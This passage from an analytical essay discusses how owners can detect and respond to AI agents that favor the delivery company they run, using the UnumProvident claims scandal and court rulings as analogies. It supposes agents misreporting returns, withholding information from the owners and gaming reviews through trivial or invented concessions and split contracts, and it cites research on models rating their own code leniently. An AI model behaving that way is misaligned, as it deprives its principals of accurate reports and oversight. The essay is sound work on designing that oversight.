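
All of these methods need performance figures, which the organization under review often produces itself. If the delivery company's agents calculate the returns, they could credit the fifth $100,000 with savings on winter overtime that came from better route planning. The reported return might then rise from 4% to 9%, and the reviewer would conclude that the company should have received even more.

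Biased quality scores also hide favoritism in the regression. The agents gave the company's proposals two points more than the warehouse's, while outsiders saw a quality gap of 1.5. If the reviewer instead uses the agents' quality scores, and those show a gap of 2.5, quality explains 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points. The estimated bias is then zero, because the control contains the favoritism the reviewer is looking for.

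This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. UnitedHealthcare said on its public web page that it approved 95.4% of requests for treatment in its private Medicare plans, implying that it refused 4.6%. According to Rigney, its official filings show that it initially refused 12.9%. The figures differ mostly because the web page counted requests approved after an appeal as approvals and combined different lines of business.

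AI agents may also judge their own work leniently without intending to. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions such as software fixes. The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model outright that it had written the code made little difference.

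In one test, the researchers measured how well the ratings separated working code from broken code. A score of 1 means that working code always gets the higher rating, and 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance. Models that rated code in a new conversation scored 0.99. When they rated their own code in the conversation where they had written it, they scored 0.92 if the rating came in a later message and 0.89 if it came in the same reply. The ratings of broken code rose the most. If the delivery company's agents behave similarly, their reports on their own purchases will be least reliable when those purchases went badly.

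The bias was much weaker when models rated another model's code, so a reviewer who tests agents on someone else's work could wrongly conclude that the agents' self-assessments are reliable. Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks and don't know how large the bias is in long, realistic ones. Having the model rate its code in a new conversation avoids most of the bias.

As with the record of decisions, the figures should come from sources the agents don't control, such as customers' delivery receipts and the warehouse's accounts. The owners should also choose the definitions. "On time" might mean within the promised hour or on the promised day, and the agents shouldn't get to pick after seeing which makes the company look better.

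This is another reason to take the oversight decisions seriously, although there were only 40 of them. If the agents stopped reporting returns by project, that one decision would leave the reviewer with no independent way to check the 100 resource decisions.

### Mistaking self-interest for skill

A reviewer who treats every successful organization as greedy will take money away from the people who use it best. A reviewer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and let high performance excuse any gain, but then no successful organization can fail the review.

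Extra funding often improves performance, which then seems to justify more funding. Suppose a delivery company and a warehouse start out equally well run. The agents give the company new vans and leave the warehouse with a forklift that breaks down every month. A year later, the company is more punctual than the warehouse. A reviewer who adjusts for punctuality will find that the company earned its next round of funding, because the adjustment removes the effect of the first round. The reviewer should instead adjust for performance as it stood before the first disputed decision.

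People who expect to lose may also stop trying. Becker describes how employers' belief that a minority is less productive can become self-fulfilling, because workers who expect to be turned away invest less in training. Likewise, the warehouse's managers might stop writing careful proposals after the agents reject the first five. Outsiders who then score the proposals blind will rate the company's higher. The reviewer can catch this by looking at the warehouse's earliest proposals, or by asking its managers what they would have proposed if they had expected a fair hearing.

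Even a high return doesn't settle what should happen to the owners' money, because the owners might want to pay off a debt or have less of their wealth depend on one business. If the company's last $100,000 had earned 9% and the warehouse's only 8%, the agents would have chosen the better investment, but they still wouldn't have known whether the owners wanted to invest the money at all. They could have asked in a short message.

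## What a proven pattern establishes and how to respond

If the reviewer has shown that the delivery company's decisions tend to favor the company, the owners still have to work out what the pattern implies about the agents and how to respond. American insurance regulators faced both questions with UnumProvident, a disability insurer whose decisions courts had been reviewing one at a time.

### UnumProvident

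Disability insurance replaces part of a person's income when illness or injury stops them from working. The insurers Unum and Provident merged in 1999 to form UnumProvident. It was the largest disability insurer in the United States, according to Meyers, in *Discretionary Language, Conflicts of Interest, and Standard of Review for ERISA Disability Plans* (2005). UnumProvident decided whether each claimant was disabled and paid valid claims from its own funds, so every denial saved it money.

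Many of its customers had insurance through an employer, so their claims fell under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits. Since a 1989 Supreme Court ruling, courts have decided such claims afresh unless the benefit plan gives the insurer discretion, in which case they overturn a denial only if the insurer abused that discretion. *McCauley v. First Unum Life Insurance* (Walker, 2008) restated the rule that when the insurer and the claimant both offer a rational reading of the plan, the insurer's reading "must be allowed to control". In *Testimony Before the Committee on Finance United States Senate*, DeBofsky (2010), a lawyer and critic of insurers, quoted a court's view that it was only a slight exaggeration to say that a decision passes if a judge can read the reasons "without a loud guffaw".

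In effect, judges asked whether each denial was within the defensible range. They usually looked only at the file the insurer had put together, so they rarely saw evidence of how it treated other claimants.

*Hangarter v. Provident Life and Accident Insurance Company* (Clifton, 2004) describes the letter that ended disability benefits for Joan Hangarter, a chiropractor with arm and neck pain. In it, the insurer refused to pay for total disability because she was working, and for partial disability because she had sold her business and "was not working". Either reason might have looked sound in a separate letter. The letter also said that ERISA governed her policy, but she had bought the policy herself and ERISA did not cover it, so a jury heard her case. The jury awarded her about $7.67 million, including $5 million in punitive damages, and the appeals court upheld the award.

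In 2003, regulators in Massachusetts, Maine and Tennessee began examining UnumProvident's claims handling as a whole, and every other state joined them. They described four concerns in *Information About the UnumProvident Settlement Concerning Disability Income Claim Handling Practices*. The company relied too heavily on its own medical staff, read outside doctors' reports unfairly, failed to consider all of a claimant's conditions together, and placed too much of the burden of proof on claimants. In November 2004 the company agreed to pay a $15 million penalty and review past denials afresh. It faced a further $145 million fine if it did not meet the terms. The regulators made no formal findings of unfair practices, because doing so would have required lengthy proceedings.

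A new unit inside the company carried out the fresh review. It covered claims that the company had denied or stopped paying, mostly between January 1997 and January 2005. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance's *Report of the Multistate Market Conduct Examination* (2008) gives the results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Notices sent to claimants | 290,903 |
| Claimants who asked to take part | 79,396 |
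| Claimants who completed the forms and had their claims reviewed | 23,190 |
| Decisions changed in whole or in part | 9,672 |

The company therefore changed 41.7% of the decisions it reviewed, which added about $676 million in benefits. It paid part of this immediately and set part aside for future payments.

A Unum spokesman told Claims Journal that the reviewers had applied new standards, so a reversal did not necessarily mean the first decision was a mistake. He also said many claimants who won had provided additional information. The company's president said the regulators' announcement "validates the steps we have taken to improve our processes", ThinkAdvisor reported.

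Both explanations for the reversals are plausible, and the published figures don't show how many reversals each accounts for. But the regulators wanted new standards because the old ones concerned them, so a denial that was correct only under the old standards could still be part of the problem. The insurer can also be responsible for missing information. In the case Walker decided, First Unum, a subsidiary, gave no weight to a detailed account of a cancer survivor's symptoms because no doctor had signed it, but never told the survivor that a signature was missing.

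### What the 41.7% can and cannot show

Claimants chose whether to take part, and about 8% of those who received notices filled in the forms. People with strong claims had more reason to respond, which would raise the reversal rate, but some of them may have already sued or been too ill to reply, which would lower it. If the company would have changed none of the other decisions, it was wrong about only 3.3% of the people it wrote to. The true figure is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

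The company also reviewed only decisions that had gone in its favor. Suppose an honest but careless insurer receives 1,000 claims, half of them valid, and decides 10% of each kind wrongly. It denies 500 claims, 50 of them by mistake, and pays 50 that it should have denied. Reviewers who looked only at the denials would find a 10% error rate, with every error favoring the insurer, even though it made just as many errors in claimants' favor. To measure whether UnumProvident's errors favored the company overall, the reviewers would have had to re-decide some of the claims it had paid.

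The reversal rate was 45.1% for group policies, which employers buy, and 22.1% for policies people bought individually. Holders of individual policies could more often take their case to a jury, so the company may have been more careful with them. But the two kinds of policy have different terms, and the people who chose to have their claims reexamined differed too, so the gap is only a hint that weak court review encouraged more wrongful denials.

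### Motive

Internal documents provide some evidence of motive. In a 1995 memo that DeBofsky quotes, an executive at Provident wrote that "the advantages of ERISA coverage in litigious situations are enormous". The listed advantages included no juries, no punitive damages and possible deference from the courts. The memo shows that someone at the company understood how weak the review was, but the quoted passage contains no instruction to deny valid claims.

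In *Saffon v. Wells Fargo & Company Long Term Disability Plan*, Kozinski (2008) wrote that UnumProvident had repeatedly denied claims it knew to be valid, and that internal memos showed senior officers relying on deferential review to avoid detection. This was a passing remark in a case about another insurer, and his source was a law review article by John Langbein. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurer's Tactics Rebuked*, plaintiffs criticized UnumProvident in lawsuits for keeping "Top 10" lists of its costliest claims and allegedly holding meetings to find ways to deny them. An executive replied that the plaintiffs' lawyers were mischaracterizing the company's conduct.

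Without evidence of this sort, a self-favoring pattern does not show intent. All four of the regulators' concerns could arise without anyone deciding to cheat. An in-house doctor who mostly sees disputed claims may grow skeptical of patients, and an overworked claims handler may leave claimants to prove everything. The insurer has little reason to correct habits that save it money. In AI agents, the pattern could come from habits learned in training or a careless line in their instructions.

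Drift matters to the principals even when nobody intends it. A claimant whose insurer wrongly denies $70,000 has lost the same amount whether the cause was greed or habit. The delivery company's owners can't spend a surplus that the agents keep in the reserve, whatever the agents' reasons. Intent, however, affects which remedy will work. An agent that favors the company out of habit will probably follow a clear instruction, but one that is looking for an advantage may seek it in another decision that its instructions don't cover.

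### From a pattern to a practice

A pattern of decisions that favor the organization might come from how it works or from a few unusual decisions. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its better long-distance driving jobs. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove that discrimination was the company's regular practice, not just isolated incidents. The government did so with statistics showing that the company had employed very few minority drivers in those jobs and with testimony from individual workers about how it had treated them. The Court warned that statistics can be rebutted and that their usefulness depends on the surrounding facts.

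The owners of the delivery company can combine evidence in the same way. Among the matched cases, 20 inconsistent pairs favored the company and four favored the owners, which suggests a practice. A few pairs described in full, such as two refunds that the agents handled by opposite rules, help the owners see how the practice works and check that the coders haven't misunderstood the business.

The Court was more demanding in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). Women who worked for the retailer wanted to sue as one group over pay and promotions, which local managers had largely decided at their own discretion. The majority did not let them sue together because it saw nothing connecting so many separate decisions. It reasoned that a company that leaves decisions to local managers has, on its face, no common practice, and that a few stores could produce a gap in the national pay and promotion figures.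 The ruling did not settle whether Wal-Mart had discriminated. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in part, argued that giving managers unguided discretion can itself be the common practice, because managers may share the same biases.

For the delivery company, the same problem arises if several agents contribute to the total. Suppose five agents each made 40 of the 200 gap decisions. Four of them favored the company 24 times each, exactly the 60% baseline, and the purchasing agent did so 34 times. The total is still 130, but the owners would be wrong to conclude that the organization as a whole leans toward the company, because the whole excess comes from purchasing. They should look at that agent's instructions first.

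AI agents can also be more alike than store managers. If all five agents run on the same model with the same general instructions, the owners have the link between decisions that the women who sued Wal-Mart could not prove. The owners can check it by giving each agent the same ten case files. If all five favor the company in the same eight files, the agents' decisions probably have a common cause.

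### From a pattern to a single decision

A proven practice may still be weak evidence about any one decision. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), Warren McCleskey, a Black man, challenged his death sentence for killing a white police officer in Georgia. He relied on a study by David Baldus and colleagues, which found that defendants accused of killing white people were more likely to be sentenced to death than those accused of killing Black people, even after the researchers adjusted for many other features of the cases.

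The majority of the Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid and still upheld the sentence. It wanted proof that someone had acted with a discriminatory purpose in McCleskey's own case. It gave several reasons why the study could not supply this:

- A different jury decides each capital case and weighs many factors, whereas an employer accused of discrimination makes many similar decisions.
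- The state had little practical chance to rebut the inference, since jurors can't be called to explain their verdicts.
- Criminal justice depends on discretion, so the Court wanted exceptionally clear proof before inferring that someone had abused it.
- Accepting the argument would invite similar challenges to other kinds of sentence.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, asked instead whether there was an unacceptable risk that race had affected the sentence. He read the study as showing that, in cases like McCleskey's, race had more likely than not made a difference, and he thought Georgia's history of racial bias in criminal law made that conclusion more credible. He called the majority's worry about further challenges "a fear of too much justice". Justice Blackmun, also dissenting, thought McCleskey had shown enough to require the state to explain itself.

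The disagreement is partly about arithmetic, and the delivery company's owners can do the same calculation. If the observed share of self-favoring resolutions is p and the baseline is b, and the lean only ever changes answers in the company's favor, then the fraction of self-favoring resolutions that exist because of the lean is

(p − b) / p.

With p at 65% and b at 60%, the fraction due to the lean is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%. A faithful agent would have reached about 12 in every 13 of the self-favoring resolutions anyway. For the fraction to exceed one half, p must be more than twice b, which is impossible with a baseline of 60% because p cannot exceed 100%. The overall count alone therefore cannot show that a particular self-favoring decision was more likely than not a result of the lean.

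The fraction is different for narrower groups of cases. Suppose the re-deciders would withhold a certain kind of complaint from the owners 10% of the time, and the agents withhold it 50% of the time. The fraction is then 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%, so the owners have good reason to doubt each decision to withhold. Among the matched cases, 20 inconsistent pairs favored the company and four went the other way. Carelessness alone would have produced about four in each direction, so the excess is about 16 of the 20, which is also 80%.

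The majority's other reasons apply less well to a company run by AI agents. One model may make all the decisions, and the owners can rerun it on the same file and take back its discretion whenever they like. But the owners should not undo a two-year-old lease, at some cost to the supplier, because of an 8% chance that the self-favoring lean produced it.

*Teamsters* offers a middle course. Once the government has proved a discriminatory practice, the Court presumes that the employer rejected each affected applicant because of it, and the employer must then show a lawful reason for the rejection. The owners could adopt that presumption for the kinds of decision where the fraction is around 80%. If they applied it to all 130 self-favoring resolutions, the presumption would be wrong about 120 of them.

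### Close cases

A proven pattern is most useful when the evidence about a particular decision is evenly balanced. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Company v. Glenn* (2008), Justice Breyer explained how a court should treat an insurer that both decides and pays claims. Wanda Glenn was a Sears employee with a serious heart condition. Her insurer, MetLife, directed her to lawyers who helped her claim Social Security benefits by arguing that she could not work. Three-quarters of the backdated benefits went to MetLife. MetLife then decided that she could do a sedentary job and stopped her disability benefits.

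The Court held that an insurer that both decides and pays claims has a conflict of interest, which judges should weigh along with other factors. Any one factor can decide the case when the others are closely balanced. The conflict should count for more if the insurer has "a history of biased claims administration", and Breyer cited Langbein's article as an account of such a history. It should count for less, perhaps nothing, if the insurer keeps its claims staff apart from its finance staff or penalizes errors regardless of whom they benefit. Breyer also noted that MetLife had taken two seemingly inconsistent positions on Glenn's health and had made money from both.

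Chief Justice Roberts agreed that there was a conflict but would have considered it only where evidence showed that it had affected the denial. The *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondent* had argued that courts should weigh the conflict without any evidence of motive. Proof of a pattern narrows the disagreement, because Roberts listed a practice of unreasonably denying good claims among the kinds of evidence he would accept.

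Six months later, Walker's court applied the rule to a member of the Unum group. John McCauley, a tax executive, had survived colon cancer but was left with severe health problems. The court upheld First Unum's first denial because a letter from McCauley's own doctor supported it. It overturned the denial of his appeal because First Unum had ignored a much more detailed account of his condition and told him that a doctor had reviewed his records when only a nurse had. The court treated the company's history as additional evidence that its conflict of interest had influenced the decision. But it upheld the first denial despite that history, and the second denial had serious faults of its own.

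The delivery company's owners can use a proven pattern in the same way. If the re-deciders split two to one in 30 of the 200 cases, and the agents favored the company in 22 of those, the owners could reopen the 22 and decide them in their own favor. They could leave alone the cases in which all three re-deciders agreed with the agents.

### Responses in order of the evidence they need

Owners have several options between ignoring a pattern and dismissing the agents. The more a response would harm a faithful organization, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

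A suspicion is enough for the owners to ask for reasons. They should ask about particular decisions before telling the agents what the reviewer found, then compare the answers with notes made when the decisions were taken. In the case Kozinski decided, MetLife did not cite a missing test of the patient's physical abilities until its final refusal, when it was too late for her to supply one. It also cited a scan showing that her spine had not deteriorated further, but it had already paid her for a year and did not explain why she was no longer disabled. A language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything, so the useful answers are those that contain a fact someone can check. If the agents say they kept the surplus because three vans had failed their inspections, the owners can ask the garage whether the vans failed.

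If the answers don't remove the suspicion, the owners can have people with no stake re-decide a sample, this time to correct decisions as well as set a baseline. The sample should include decisions that favored the owners, which UnumProvident's reassessment left out. Suppose the outsiders reject 12 of 40 sampled decisions, and would have decided 10 of those for the owners and two for the company. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time. The owners can then correct any of the 12 that are still reversible.

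The owners can also write an instruction that closes the gap, such as "pay us any surplus above $5,000 at the end of each quarter, unless we agree otherwise in writing". They don't need to prove a self-favoring pattern first, since they are entitled to settle any question they don't want the agents deciding. The instruction also makes later reviews easier, because keeping $20,000 would now be a breach that anyone could spot from a single decision. UnumProvident's settlement did something similar by requiring the company to consider all of a claimant's conditions together and use more independent medical examinations. The drawback of a fixed rule is that the agents may have to pay out money a week before they need it for repairs. New wording can also leave new gaps, so the owners should try it on a few past cases first.

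Requiring approval for a class of decisions takes better evidence, because it slows good decisions along with bad ones. The requirement should cover only the class where the reviewer found the lean. At the delivery company, that might be the 40 decisions a year about what the owners get to see, or less than one request a week. If the owners had to approve all 200, they would probably start approving without reading. Participants in Yan's study approved most of the overreach that went ahead, so each request should set out the alternatives as well as the agents' preferred answer.

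Withdrawing discretion needs the strongest evidence. California's insurance commissioner withdrew approval from policies that gave insurers discretion over claims, and at least six other states did the same. Kozinski calls this a "nationwide vote of no confidence" that UnumProvident seems to have provoked. Insurers could still decide claims, but without the discretion clause, courts would no longer defer to their decisions. The change applied only to future policies because the commissioner could not rewrite existing contracts. For the delivery company, withdrawing discretion would mean treating the agents' decisions about money as proposals that the owners can reject without showing that the proposals are unreasonable.

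The burden of withdrawing discretion depends on who must then make the decisions. DeBofsky cites an actuarial study which estimated that ending insurers' discretion would raise premiums by at most 4%. But Breyer declined to have courts decide most benefit claims afresh, citing an estimate that 1.9 million people a year had health claims denied under ERISA plans. Federal courts received 257,507 civil cases of all kinds in 2007. Two owners with day jobs would likewise have too much to decide if every choice about a van came to them.

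The owners should say at the start what would lead them to lift any restriction they impose. In weighing First Unum's history, Walker's court noted that the company had not argued that its procedures had changed. The delivery company's agents might regain control of surpluses after a year in which the re-deciders reject no more decisions in one direction than in the other.

### False alarms and misses

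Acting against a faithful organization wastes the owners' time and discourages good management, while failing to act against a leaning one lets its gains build up. Owners can compare the two risks by estimating what each response costs, whether or not there is a lean, and how much it would save if there is one. The figures below are invented for the delivery company, and each response is meant to replace the one above it:

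| Response | Yearly cost | Yearly saving if the lean is real | Better than the row above if the chance of a lean exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasons | $200 | $4,000 | 5% |
| Re-decide a sample | $1,200 | $12,000 | 12.5% |
| Write an instruction | $3,000 | $18,000 | 30% |
| Require approval for one class | $7,000 | $26,000 | 50% |
| Withdraw discretion | $16,000 | $36,000 | 90% |

The last column is the extra cost divided by the extra saving. Moving from an instruction to approvals, for example, costs another $4,000 and saves another $8,000 if there is a lean, so it is worth doing only if a lean is more likely than not. An owner who puts the chance of a lean at 13% should stop at re-deciding a sample, and one who puts it at 42% should write an instruction. Re-deciding a sample also gives the owners better evidence, which the table doesn't count, so it is worth more than the savings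 shown.

The significance threshold also determines how many mistakes of each kind the owners make. In a hypothetical group of 100 organizations, each makes 200 independent decisions, and the baseline is 60%. Ten have a true rate of 65%, and the other 90 are faithful. At the usual two-sided 5% level, the test detects a lean toward the organization in about three of the ten, missing the other seven, and wrongly flags about two of the 90. At a 20% level, it detects about six of the ten but wrongly flags about nine of the 90.

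The looser threshold is better suited to asking questions and re-deciding a sample, since nine faithful organizations lose little by answering a letter, and the stricter one to deciding who has to seek approval or loses discretion. The owners should also tell the agents' developers, and anyone else they inform, which threshold they used, because "the reviewer found a lean" means much less at 20% than at 5%.

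### Passing the test with trivial concessions

An organization that knows how the owners measure its lean can lower the result by conceding small matters, without changing how it makes large decisions. In the earlier example with 20 large decisions, ten more concessions on small matters such as uniforms would have brought the delivery company's count down to the baseline. The agents would still have favored the company in 18 of the large decisions (90%), but in only 102 of the 180 small ones (57%), a difference of about 2.9 standard errors. That difference is a sign of trivial concessions if the re-deciders show no similar difference between large and small cases.

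Agents could also invent small decisions to concede them. Say they raise 40 new questions about things like the color of parcel labels and answer every one in the owners' favor. The company's share then drops to 130 of 240, or 54%. Giving large decisions ten times the weight of small ones only partly solves this. If the reviewer assumes a 60% baseline for the new questions too, the weighted excess still falls from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.7.

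A baseline for each case is a better defense. If the re-deciders would have favored the company on only 10% of the new questions, conceding all 40 earns the agents almost no credit, because faithful agents would have conceded most of them anyway. The weighted excess stays at about 2.6.

The agents could also exploit the rules for counting. They could combine five lease extensions into one decision so that the extensions count only once, or split a $60,000 contract into three to stay below the amount that requires approval. Or they could give only vague reasons, which would leave the reviewer without similar cases to compare. The reviewer should define what counts as one decision, link contracts with the same supplier, and report any rise in the number of decisions that lack a specific reason.

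This can happen even if no agent plans to deceive. Suppose the owners keep changing the model or its instructions until the share of self-favoring resolutions falls to 60%. They will stop at the first version that passes, which might still favor itself in large matters but not in small ones. The reviewer can guard against this by testing the final version on cases that weren't used to choose it.

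UnumProvident knew in advance that it would owe a $145 million fine if examiners found errors in more than 7% of the claims they reviewed. So that the company couldn't choose which claims they saw, the examiners obtained databases of all the relevant decisions and drew random samples themselves. They found error rates of 4% in both groups of reassessed claims, and of 3% and 0% in newer decisions. But the samples had only 50 or 100 files each. A unit with a true error rate of 10% would have about an 11% chance of showing two or fewer errors in 50 files, as both of the 50-file samples did. The examiners had also reported the results of five earlier rounds of checks to the company, which probably helped it improve but also taught it what they were looking for.

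Owners of a company run by AI agents can tell the agents that reviews happen and what faithful conduct means, without saying which months or kinds of decision they will examine. They can also measure the result directly in money. If the company's reserve is $90,000 larger at the end of the year than the re-deciders' answers would have left it, the difference will show however many concessions the agents made about uniforms.
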